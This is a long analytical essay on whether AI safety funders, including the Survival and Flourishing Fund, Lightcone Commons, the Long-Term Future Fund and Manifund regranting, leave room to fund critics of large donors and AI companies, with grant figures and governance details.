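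The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders between rounds, but three of the nine it named in 2025 had also served the year before, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Two of those three, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the technology ethicist Nell Watson, sat on the Freedom track both times. An applicant whose support comes mainly from that track depends on Tallinn continuing to choose recommenders like these two.

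### Judges with something at stake

Two of the Main track's judges, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1.6 million in the same round. The announcement doesn't mention how the fund handled this. According to a recommender in an earlier round, judges in that round declared their conflicts of interest at the start and the group voted on them. A judge with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't fund the organisation. The recommender thought this hurt the organisation less than one might expect, since any other judge could fund it instead.

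The 2025 figures fit that rule. If Soares and Bourgon stood aside, their institute received $46,000 from the other four Main track judges. Almost all the rest came from a track that neither of them judged.

Recusal of this kind prevents favouritism, but critics may worry that judges will hold their criticism against them. Someone who had publicly attacked the institute would still have found two of its leaders on the panel. They couldn't have blocked a grant, but they could have argued against it in the meetings and might have persuaded judges who respected them. Because three judges were anonymous, an applicant couldn't know everyone they had to worry about. But anonymity also lets a judge back an unpopular applicant without having to explain it to friends.

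Judges also have to consider the donor's views. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes the basic idea as several recommenders competing to convince the funders to fund their choices. A judge who champions someone Tallinn dislikes may therefore lose some influence over other funding decisions. The published tables don't show that this has happened, but it would be very hard to see if it had.

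Lack of time probably makes reputation more important as well. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 judges had more than 200 applications to consider even after the first filter. The fund supposedly asks each judge for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if they look at every one. Mowshowitz spends far longer than that and still felt short of time. A judge in a hurry will rely more on what they already know about an applicant or have heard from friends, which puts strangers at a disadvantage and people with a reputation for making trouble at a greater one.

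### The catch in matching pledges

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began making part of its grants as matching pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money from other donors. The fund wanted to bring in more donors and make its grantees more independent, both of which advocates of funder pluralism also want. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations.

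Each organisation chose its own deadline and its own matching rate, from 0.25 to 4. It had to raise a sum equal to its pledge divided by the rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a pledge of $1,392,000 at a rate of 1, so it had to raise the same amount by the end of 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 0.25 for its $696,000 pledge, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million.

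Organisations that accepted a pledge got a better score, because the software counted the effect of the outside money too. A group with many loyal small donors therefore ranks higher, and it can also tell those donors that their gifts have a larger effect.

A group that other donors are avoiding is in a much worse position. As long as the pledge isn't full and nobody else steps in, losing an outside donation of size D costs

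D × (1 + matching rate)

Tallinn's matching pledge magnifies the punishment when a donor withdraws over criticism, even though he has no wish to punish anyone. If a donor withdraws $100,000 after a rude blog post, the group loses $200,000 at a matching rate of 1, or $400,000 at the rate of 3 that one recipient chose.

Of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, only $215,000 was unconditional. That equaled its speculation grant, so the institute would get no further money from the round until other donors gave. AI Safety Camp could count on $90,000 and had to find donors for the remaining $110,000 of its recommendation. Applicants could decline to have a pledge, but unpopular applicants, who had the most reason to want secure money, gave up the better score by doing so.

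The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried to attract other donors by publishing a list of the grants it would have made with a bigger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates two scenarios, one with an additional $5 million and one with an additional $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received another $1.21 million in the larger scenario. The list can help a group raise money, but the simulation extends Tallinn's weights on the judges, so a donor who follows it also copies his opinion of which judges to trust.

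### From one fortune to two

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round of $14 million to $28 million for 2026, with Tallinn as the only donor. It ultimately recommended $63 million, of which $29 million came from Moskovitz.

The round was more than twice as large as the top of the estimate, which is good news for people who need money. The benefit is less clear for people who have annoyed Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving. They could previously regard the fund as a source of someone else's money, but about 46% of its main round now comes from him. Donors keep the final say over their own money, so Moskovitz could presumably decline his part of a grant to a person he dislikes, and Tallinn could still pay. Such a critic is no worse off than before if Tallinn's own contribution hasn't shrunk. But they shouldn't count the additional $29 million as a second source of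 funding.

Other donors had contributed before. In late 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn helped to found, supplied about $1.5 million of the listed grants. A separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran at the same time with different judges, and Tallinn was its largest donor as well. Lightspeed decided first, and the older fund took its amounts into account to avoid giving the same applicants too much. An applicant that year could therefore apply to both programmes and still be asking mainly for Tallinn's money.

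The different panels did matter, though. Lightspeed recommended $88,900 for Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI, while the older fund's own process gave neither anything. The older fund's panel knew about Lightspeed's grants, however, so it may have given nothing only because it thought both already had enough.

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

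Tallinn has money in the industry that many of his grantees criticise. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that he had led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and named Moskovitz among the other investors. So the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two main donors in 2026 had both invested in Anthropic. A grantee who campaigns to stop companies like Anthropic is asking two of its investors to fund that campaign.

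Tallinn has paid for a good deal of this anyway. The 2025 round recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which rates how AI companies handle safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps people inside those companies raise concerns. It also recommended a large sum for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, and $783,000, partly as a matching pledge, for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting that might embarrass any of the companies.

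These grants went to real critics of the industry, but a list of winners doesn't show how many similar applicants were rejected. PauseAI US once headed a fundraising appeal on Manifund "SFF main round did us dirty!" We can't tell from the slogan what happened, and many applicants feel that way about rejections they deserved. Anyone trying to tell whether Tallinn's investment affected a decision would need to see the rejected applications and the judges' curves. The fund allows its recommenders to publish their own curves if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

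Criticising Tallinn himself is a harder test, and there is little evidence on it. In a post published before the fund had announced its grants, the 2026 recommender called the fund slow and a bad experience for applicants and judges. The person who runs the process replied in public, which is healthy, but complaints about speed and procedure are the easiest kind for any funder to accept.

The money is enough to live on for those who get it. The median recommendation in 2025 was about $240,000, and the list includes $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $202,000 for research led by James Payor, both individual researchers. People without an employer need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on their behalf. They also need savings because a full round takes six to eight months, although a speculation grant usually arrives within a month of approval.

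### A marketplace for donors

In July 2026 Habryka opened a version of the S-process to any large donor. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where donors share applications, read the opinions of judges (called "evaluators"), and split the cost of projects that more than one of them likes. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned a new round every three months.

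Each evaluator enters a funding order, a ranked list of what they would fund and up to what amount. Donors can put projects, evaluators, or both in their own funding orders. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount both want to give. If one wants to give more, that donor pays the rest alone.

Suppose one donor has $10 million and wants a project to have $100,000, and another has $5 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays $66,667 and the second pays $33,333. The second donor then adds the last $50,000, for a total of $83,333.

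If the project publishes an attack on the richer donor and that donor drops the project, the smaller donor pays the whole $150,000 under these rules. The project loses nothing, but the smaller donor has $66,667 less for everything further down their list. Funder pluralism works as it should here, as long as the remaining donor is willing and rich enough. A donor with only $100,000 for the whole round couldn't have funded the project in full.

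The rules give donors and evaluators no way to block each other's grants. Habryka can refuse to send a particular grant through his own non-profit or company, but the donor can then send it directly. The rules also discourage donors from backing out if they read an unwelcome essay after locking in their final allocations. They have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

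Before that point a donor can leave at any time, which matters because of who the donors are. Habryka's tentative list for the first round was:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others give $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3m |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
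| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

The total is roughly $24 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62%. Their shares are linked, because Tallinn requires $10 million from other donors, and without Moskovitz those on the list come to about $9.3 million. If Moskovitz had left and nobody had made up the difference, the round could have lost up to $15 million. The anonymous donors might easily have given more, and Tallinn might have relaxed his condition. Still, the second-largest donor to a platform without vetoes can have a good deal of power because he can leave.

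The smaller funders aren't all new sources of money either. Caleb Parikh leads both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and he is also one of the evaluators. Tallinn's money had supported the Long-Term Future Fund through the 2023 round. The two anonymous donors may be the most important people on the list, since their money might be wholly separate, but a critic can't tell whether it is while they remain anonymous.

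Moskovitz put $5 million into a platform controlled by Habryka, one of his critics, and this counts in his favour. A donor who wanted to keep his critics short of money would be unlikely to do that. Lightcone Infrastructure had lost Good Ventures' support, and Habryka has no obvious reason to protect Moskovitz.

### The same judges again

Besides Habryka and Parikh, the evaluators confirmed for the first round were Mowshowitz, Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Mowshowitz and Soares had both been recommenders at the older fund in 2025, and Habryka had helped design its process. Van Nostrand's name appears on three of the 2023 Lightspeed grants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had agreed to join later.

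The seven are independent-minded, and several enjoy public arguments. But two of them come from one institute, and someone the older fund had turned down would face some of the same judges. Habryka also published a list of people he hoped to recruit, none of whom had agreed. It included Scott Alexander, another former recommender, and Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind. An evaluator employed by an AI company would have a conflict of interest in judging that company's critics.

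An evaluator can join only if Habryka selects them or a donor brings them. The second route seems much more promising for critics, because a donor from outside the field could bring a trusted outsider whose opinion nobody else on the platform shares.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, though Habryka reduces the fee for very large donors. An evaluator could therefore earn up to $100,000 each round from a donor who follows their advice with $5 million. Evaluators who want donors to keep following them have a reason to avoid recommending those donors' critics, so dependent critique can reappear among the evaluators. Mowshowitz worried that taking part could damage his and other evaluators' ability to think clearly and independently. He was less worried because it hadn't done so during his rounds at the older fund, but he planned to watch for it.

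Sharing information could also make the donors' decisions more alike. Lightcone's staff give every application a star rating before evaluators see it. In later rounds, evaluators will be able to read earlier comments on an applicant if the people who wrote them made them widely visible. One application can now reach eight donors, which saves a critic a lot of work, but one damaging comment can reach all eight too. Applicants can't read the evaluations, so they can't respond to it. In the earlier arithmetic, the platform adds donors but makes them less likely to decide independently.

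For someone who has just lost a grant, the platform is probably more useful than the older fund. Individuals can apply without a sponsor by giving four short answers. Habryka planned to answer most applicants about two months after the deadline and pay them within another month. Donors can also give budgets to people who make grants immediately, although he expected few of these at first. Unlike the older fund, the platform gives matching pledges no special treatment, so an unpopular applicant no longer ranks lower for wanting unconditional money.

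The first recommendations were due by about 23 October 2026. If Tallinn or an anonymous donor paid for a grant to a critic of Moskovitz, it would show that another donor's money can replace his, while a share paid by Moskovitz himself would show that he tolerates the criticism. Outsiders can tell who paid only if the platform publishes the donors for each grant, as the older fund does.

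## Did the Long-Term Future Fund become independent of Open Philanthropy?

For years, a researcher who needed $40,000 to live on for six months would probably have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences, groups and courses for the movement, set up the fund in 2017 as part of EA Funds. Part-time managers, many of whom worked in AI safety, chose the grants. By August 2026, when its closure was announced, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds.

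The Long-Term Future Fund separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023, partly to make people more willing to disagree with that funder. This is probably the clearest attempt in AI safety to encourage criticism by separating funders.

### How close the two had been

EA Funds openly described its ties to Open Philanthropy in an August 2023 announcement. Asya Bergal had chaired the Long-Term Future Fund since February 2021 and had joined Open Philanthropy's staff two months later. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of both EA Funds and CEA. Zabel also met regularly with Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, for updates and to advise him on strategy. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and had supplied a substantial part of its grant money over the previous year.

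Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had come from other donors. Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its own contribution and saw little of what the fund's managers did, except through the staff it shared with the fund.

Parikh also said that several managers had thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's evaluator of EA Funds believed necessary. Cremer had seen the same habit in senior scholars, who protected a funder's interests without being asked. Because of this habit, the share of a fund's money that comes from one funder is a poor measure of the fund's independence from it. A critic whom Open Philanthropy turned down in 2022 could have applied to a fund that got most of its money elsewhere and still faced a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy and managers who wondered what Open Philanthropy would think.

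Parikh hoped the separation would make his managers feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy and let EA Funds pursue work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Bergal would step down as chair in October, and Parikh would meet with a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds was unlikely to let future fund chairs work at Open Philanthropy, though Parikh didn't firmly commit to this. One reader pointed out that ordinary fund managers could still work at both organizations.

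Another reader asked how the change would bring in a wider range of perspectives. Parikh replied in the comments under the EA Funds post that the managers wouldn't deliberately steer away from Open Philanthropy's perspective but would decide some cases differently. That seems the right aim, because a fund that chose whatever Open Philanthropy disliked would still let Open Philanthropy determine its grants.

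### Two dollars for every one

In place of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered to give $2 for every $1 that other people donated, up to $3.5 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and the same for its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. The offer lasted six months. Parikh's forecast for the Long-Term Future Fund was bleak:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Expected donations | $120,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $240,000 |
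| Total income | $360,000 |
| Grants the managers wanted to make | $1,000,000 |
| Left unfunded | $640,000 |

Each new dollar donated was matched with two more, so another $213,000 a month in donations would have closed the funding gap. Without the match, the expected donations would have covered only 12% of what the managers wanted to give away.

In the short run, the separation made the fund more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had previously supplied less than half of the fund's money, but it would now supply two-thirds of what the match brought in. Until the match ran out, an outside donor who withdrew $100,000 would also cost the fund $200,000 in matching money, for a total loss of $300,000. Tallinn's matching pledges magnify withdrawals in the same way.

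Zabel addressed the first problem by letting other people decide how much Open Philanthropy paid. She wanted the match to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and said nobody should read it as a strong endorsement of the funds. Open Philanthropy wouldn't match gifts from donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million, because it didn't want to replace one dominant donor with another. This is a sensible design for a funder that wants less influence. But the match also required the funds to operate broadly as they had before. That condition conflicts somewhat with the aim of doing things that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, because the managers might lose the match if they did them.

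The appeal went much better than Parikh had forecast. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September, or $3.3 million with the match. By 21 December, donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to claim all $3.5 million in matching funds. The total was at least $5.25 million, compared with the $6 million the managers had wanted to spend over six months.

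Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) lists about $5.03 million for the two funds' grants and operating costs, which probably includes most of Open Philanthropy's contribution. By December 2023, Open Philanthropy owed the two funds about $4.8 million under the match.

### Fewer grants of the same size

Applicants had a worse year than the fundraising suggests. The fund's reports for the periods before and after the separation, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, allow a direct comparison:

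| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16m | $5.36m |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The average grant hardly changed, so the managers coped by rejecting more applicants. Multiplying the last two rows gives a crude value for an application, which fell from about $14,000 in the first period to about $7,000 in the second. The fund was never going to be enough for someone who had to replace a $200,000 budget, and it became about half as useful to them during the separation.

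The separation does not explain all of this. The managers first raised their funding bar, the standard a project has to meet, at the end of 2022, when the whole field had less money after FTX collapsed. They raised it again when the fund ran short of cash, and the bar peaked around September 2023, a month after the announcement. They lowered it once they had the matched money, and by spring 2024 it was back to roughly its early 2023 level.

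This period was hard on applicants. The managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed their bar, and didn't always tell the applicants. In a comment under the April report from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one applicant described emailing twice in four months without an answer. A fund manager apologised. Even if the fund is independent, someone who has just lost a grant after criticising a funder can't easily wait four months for a reply.

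The lasting drawback of the separation was probably uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues expected the funding bar to vary more because it would depend more on individual donations than it had in 2022 and earlier. They wanted institutional donors and larger individual donors to steady the fund, but relying on them would also have brought back some of the dependence the fund was trying to escape.

### Who got the money

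In late 2024, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers argued for the fund as a counterweight to the AI companies in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. AI companies pay for a large part of technical safety research, so people who hope to work at one may hesitate to criticise it. Most of the big funders also had real or perceived conflicts of interest, through investments or friendships. The manager didn't think one small fund could balance this, but preferred one such funder to none. The manager also claimed that the fund tolerated bad publicity better than most and could take over some areas that Good Ventures was leaving.

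Grants to critics are much harder to find than the argument for making them. Zhang and colleagues described six grants in detail, and none was for criticising a funder or an AI company. The largest was $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI risk. The six were mostly for research and education, and they show what the managers were proud of. Zhang warned that they weren't typical, so they don't show that the fund avoided critics.

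One of the six also shows how hard it is to keep researchers independent of the companies. The fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, partly to study the inner workings of language models. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. Being hired was good for the researchers, but they may have been thinking about a job at a company while on grants meant to free them from the companies.

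The fund also spent a good deal on the same kinds of people as Open Philanthropy. More than two-thirds of each group at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, usually applied to the fund. A regular donor asked in the comments whether it should leave early-career grants mostly to Open Philanthropy and spend its money on work Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. For critics, this would have been a better use of a small budget. Under the 2023 announcement, another commenter said they understood that people who had received money from Open Philanthropy, or might in future, couldn't apply to the fund by default, and asked whether the separation would change that. If the commenter was right, the rule excluded the people who had an Open Philanthropy grant to lose.

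Some of the fund's private grants may have gone to critics. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 grantees asked for anonymous public reports, and another 13 asked for no public report at all. These 38 were 27% of the grantees and received about $1.3 million, a quarter of the money. Privacy could protect a grantee who had annoyed a larger funder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fund supported such people. Zhang had become slightly less keen on anonymous grants, suspecting that some people asked for anonymity merely because they found it annoying for others to know who funded them. Another manager disagreed.

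The managers leaned towards a project if one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral, which should have helped unpopular applicants a little. For example, they voted to give $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field, after one manager strongly supported it and two who had examined it closely weren't convinced. But unlike a recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an enthusiastic manager couldn't overrule the others. Critics tend to provoke active dislike, which hurt an applicant's chances more than indifference did.

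There is better evidence that the fund could keep a critic among its managers. Oliver Habryka had said publicly that he thought the movement was causing harm, and at least one forum user asked him to resign. Habryka objected that a movement that responds this way will drive out everyone who has doubts. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund was probably still doing good overall, and he was still a member when it closed.

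The fund could also make people nervous about criticising it. One comment on the 2023 announcement came from a former applicant whose experience with EA Funds had been a significant part of their decision to close AI Safety Support, another organisation in the field. They said they might one day "find the courage to say more about this publicly". Someone replied with an apology and an offer to talk privately, which was kind but also kept the complaint out of public view. The fund was much smaller than Open Philanthropy, but for many people who wanted a small research grant, it was the obvious place to apply and sometimes the only one. They had as much reason to be careful about criticising it as others had with Open Philanthropy.

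### A new dependence on the host

In November 2023, three months after the separation, the trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity, which legally housed the fund, decided to turn all of its projects into independent organisations (EV UK, 2025). They expected the charity itself to wind down eventually. EA Funds had two full-time employees, an annual turnover of at least $10 million, and grantees in many countries, which made the rules for its grants complicated. It could try to operate on its own or find another host.

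The fund went back to CEA, which had run it until 2020. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (April 2025), Caleb Parikh, Zach (CEA's chief executive) and Oscar (its chief of staff) wrote that they thought EA Funds was most likely to survive inside CEA, which was already building up its own operations team. The fund managers would keep choosing grants, and CEA would check them for legal and other problems, much as Effective Ventures had done.

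By then Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for EA Funds' grants, and the three didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. The separation had worked, at least in the narrow sense that the Long-Term Future Fund was no longer giving away Open Philanthropy's money.

Open Philanthropy was still paying for the staff who administered the fund's grants. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) lists $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. Losing that money would have hurt, but the sum was small enough for other donors to replace. The fund had ended its direct dependence on Open Philanthropy's grants by moving into CEA, a charity that itself relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy had given CEA $23.2 million in general support, more than CEA spent on its operations in all of 2025. Caleb and his co-authors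 expected no restrictions on grants as a condition of that support, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for any.

CEA also has its own interests. The merger announcement admitted that a project competing with CEA might find it harder to get funding, and that the grantmakers could become biased towards CEA in ways that nobody could entirely correct. It denied any wish to shield CEA's programmes from criticism, but listed improving the movement's brand among the things EA Funds would help with. Anyone seeking a grant to investigate the movement would have been applying to an organisation trying to repair the movement's reputation.

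Another, more immediate drawback was that CEA and Effective Ventures stopped processing new grants for June and July 2025. EA Funds warned that requests it received after 9 May would have to wait until August at the earliest.

### Why the managers closed it

In February 2026, after the merger, Zach and Oscar wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that the fund was in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire a full-time leader, and that they planned to relaunch it under a new name. Two months later, the new director of EA Funds acknowledged that some applicants across the funds had waited too long for decisions and that fundraising had been too limited.

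In August, Parikh announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers were stepping back. They had other work that seemed more valuable, including Lightcone Commons. He also thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge and find it hard to back good ideas with low status. And the fund was less necessary than in 2017, because other funders now make many small grants for AI safety, policy and career changes.

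His last reason bears most directly on critics. The grants he was most excited about had often created the most legal risk for CEA, or risks to its reputation and the movement's. They included grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he gradually began to base what he was willing to consider on what CEA could manage.

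This account is unusually candid about how a funder comes to avoid certain applicants. The head of the fund knew which applications would cause trouble and became less willing to consider them, so nobody at CEA needed to reject anything. His managers had similarly once given Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than Open Philanthropy wanted. People who criticise AI companies often work alone or close to policy, so this caution would tend to affect them even if nobody objected to their opinions. In 2024 the fund had advertised its tolerance for bad publicity, which was harder to maintain when another organisation bore part of the risk.

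Parikh didn't say that CEA had stopped a grant to a critic. He thought CEA's trade-off was reasonable, though he wanted to make a different one, and he stressed that most of what the fund supported had caused no difficulty.

The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, enough for more than seven months of grants at the 2023–24 rate, so it didn't close for lack of money. Independence did leave it short of money for a year or so, though FTX's collapse caused much of the shortage. Dependence on a host did more lasting damage, because the fund couldn't fix it by raising more money. To escape the host's caution, EA Funds would have needed its own lawyers, finance staff and board, as well as a willingness to be sued or embarrassed, which would have been hard for an organisation with two full-time employees.

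### The Transformative AI Fund

About $2.8 million of the balance is going to the old fund's existing applicants and other long-term projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The departing managers still have the final say over the money distributed there. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that the fees were a smaller problem than who would receive the grants, since in such a small field much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding it.

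The remaining $0.9 million or so is a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at CEA named after AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full time and previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, so at least one important judge of applications comes from outside the old team. Parikh is an adviser. Anyone can apply at any time, without an introduction. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and promises quarterly reports, which will include private grants only in the totals.

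The new arrangement is in some ways better for a critic than the 2025 fund was. A full-time team should answer faster, and Lundin has less history with the applicants. The unusual grants that Parikh found difficult remain within the fund's scope, and he understood that CEA was working on better ways to handle them. But CEA still hosts the fund and has the same reputation to protect.

The Transformative AI Fund also has to find its own donors. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, from the donation adviser Giving What We Can, says the group can't apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to a new team with a different scope. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which leaves small donors with fewer established places to give. Much of the old fund's independence came from their donations. Until they return, the new fund has its seed money, which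 would support about nine researchers for a year at $100,000 each, the amount the old fund used as a typical stipend.

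## Do regranting and crowdfunding pay for people whom large funders turn down?

Small donors who used to give through the Long-Term Future Fund can directly fund proposals posted on Manifund. Manifund also runs a regranting programme, in which donors fund budgets that individuals, called regrantors, spend at their own discretion. A critic can get funding through either route without persuading a committee.

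### Getting a yes from one person

A regrant starts when a donor gives money to Manifund's charity. Manifund chooses most of the regrantors, but its rules also let donors who give about $50,000 or more work with it to nominate people who share their values. A regrantor finds a project, on the site or elsewhere, and explains publicly why they are funding it. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and charitable, which generally excludes political campaigns and lobbying. They can veto a grant for any reason, but they expect to usually defer to the regrantor. The money can reach the recipient less than a week after the recommendation.

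Ozzie Gooen, who had inside experience of both the Long-Term Future Fund and an earlier regranting programme, told Manifund that he rather liked the fund's system of averaging votes because he made better grants in a team. He may be right about the average grant, but under regranting, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a critic needs only one enthusiast. If 13 regrantors decide separately and each has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to fund a particular critic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%.

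Manifund encourages regrantors to use this freedom. In its 2025 announcement, it told them that Open Philanthropy sometimes sees a good opportunity but can't fund it because of the risk to its reputation, and is sometimes wrong about a proposal.

But the host can withdraw this freedom. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, Oliver Habryka said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had suddenly blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations. About 25 of them had expected the money, and he guessed that the decision held up between $3 million and $10 million. This is only Habryka's account, and he was about to launch a competing platform. But many critics of the AI companies work in advocacy, and the speculators who wanted to back them apparently couldn't overrule the fund. Manifund could use its veto to do the same. It rejected two recommendations at the end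 of 2023, but only because regrantors had offered more money than it had left.

### Everything is public except the donor

Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It has advised people with sensitive projects to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy instead. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, and a critic may have good reasons to avoid the other two.

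Anyone who publicly proposes to investigate an AI company reveals the plan to that company before receiving any money. If nobody funds the proposal, a future employer may still find it by searching for the applicant's name. One commenter on the 2023 launch pointed out that this hurts people with unusual names more than people with common ones. Chen thought that almost nothing should be private, admitted that this was idiosyncratic, and gave himself a 30% chance of changing course within a year.

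Regrantors are also publicly associated with the projects they fund. Manifund thought a regranting budget would let Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, support projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly, but he would have had to endorse them himself. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists every regrant, shows none from him between April 2025 and June 2026. He may have just been busy, since two of the other nine regrantors announced for 2025 don't appear either.

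Donors, by contrast, can stay anonymous. A donor known only as D supplied most of the money in 2023, and the 2025 announcement doesn't name the donors behind its $2.25 million. Critics can therefore learn who approved their grants and why without learning who funded them or whom they should avoid offending.

Openness does help critics, partly by making the funder easier to criticise. An anonymous reader used the 2023 list to ask why Chen's wife, who had little experience of grantmaking, had $50,000 to give away. Chen replied that she worked on the site, that they both needed to test it by making grants, and that readers could judge her grants for themselves.

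### From the Future Fund to Manifund

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the Future Fund, a large grantmaker financed by FTX. In 2022 the Future Fund gave budgets to regrantors, paid them for their work, and concluded that regranting was the most promising method it had tried. Manifund later estimated that the Future Fund had distributed roughly $100 million in six months.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the regrantors all lost their budgets at once, however different their opinions were, because their money came from the same fortune. Recipients also had to worry about money they already had, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments made before it failed (known as clawback). AI Safety Camp, which had received some of FTX's money, froze $255,000 in case it had to pay it back. Other funders had become especially slow to answer people looking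 for replacement funding, according to Manifund, whose staff had been among those waiting.

Manifund's programme, which opened in 2023, has been much smaller:

| Period | Regrantors | Typical budget | Regranted | Known source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | $400,000 for five, $50,000 for eleven | about $1.9m | D, plus a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | Not given | Not given | about $1.2m | Not given |
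| April 2025 to June 2026 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0m | Not given |
| Plans for 2026 | 10 to 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2m to $5m hoped for | Outside donors, and some regrantors' own money |

The figure in the second row is derived by subtraction from the programme's total of $5.1 million. In 2023, D funded the five large budgets. Manifund funded the small ones mainly from its Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, so the money probably came from Jaan Tallinn. Manifund also asked Open Philanthropy for money but didn't get any. The programme was not an arm of Open Philanthropy, but someone who had offended Tallinn would again have been asking many people who were giving out his money.

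The number of regrantors also overstates how many people a critic could persuade. Manifund found in 2023 that most of the well-known people with $400,000 budgets were too busy to look for projects, and that some spent much of their money in the last few weeks of the year. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the exception and made nine grants.

### Where the regrantors work

Two of the ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 worked at AI companies, Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Tamay Besiroglu at the start-up Mechanize. A third, Marius Hobbhahn, led Apollo Research, which had received early funding from Open Philanthropy and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. So at least three of the ten had an employer or a funder that a critic might worry about. The number is probably higher, because six of the others worked at organisations in or close to a field that gets most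 of its money from Coefficient Giving.

Ethan Perez of Anthropic joined later. He and Nanda made about 28% of the regrants by value between April 2025 and June 2026, and more than half of that money went to Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

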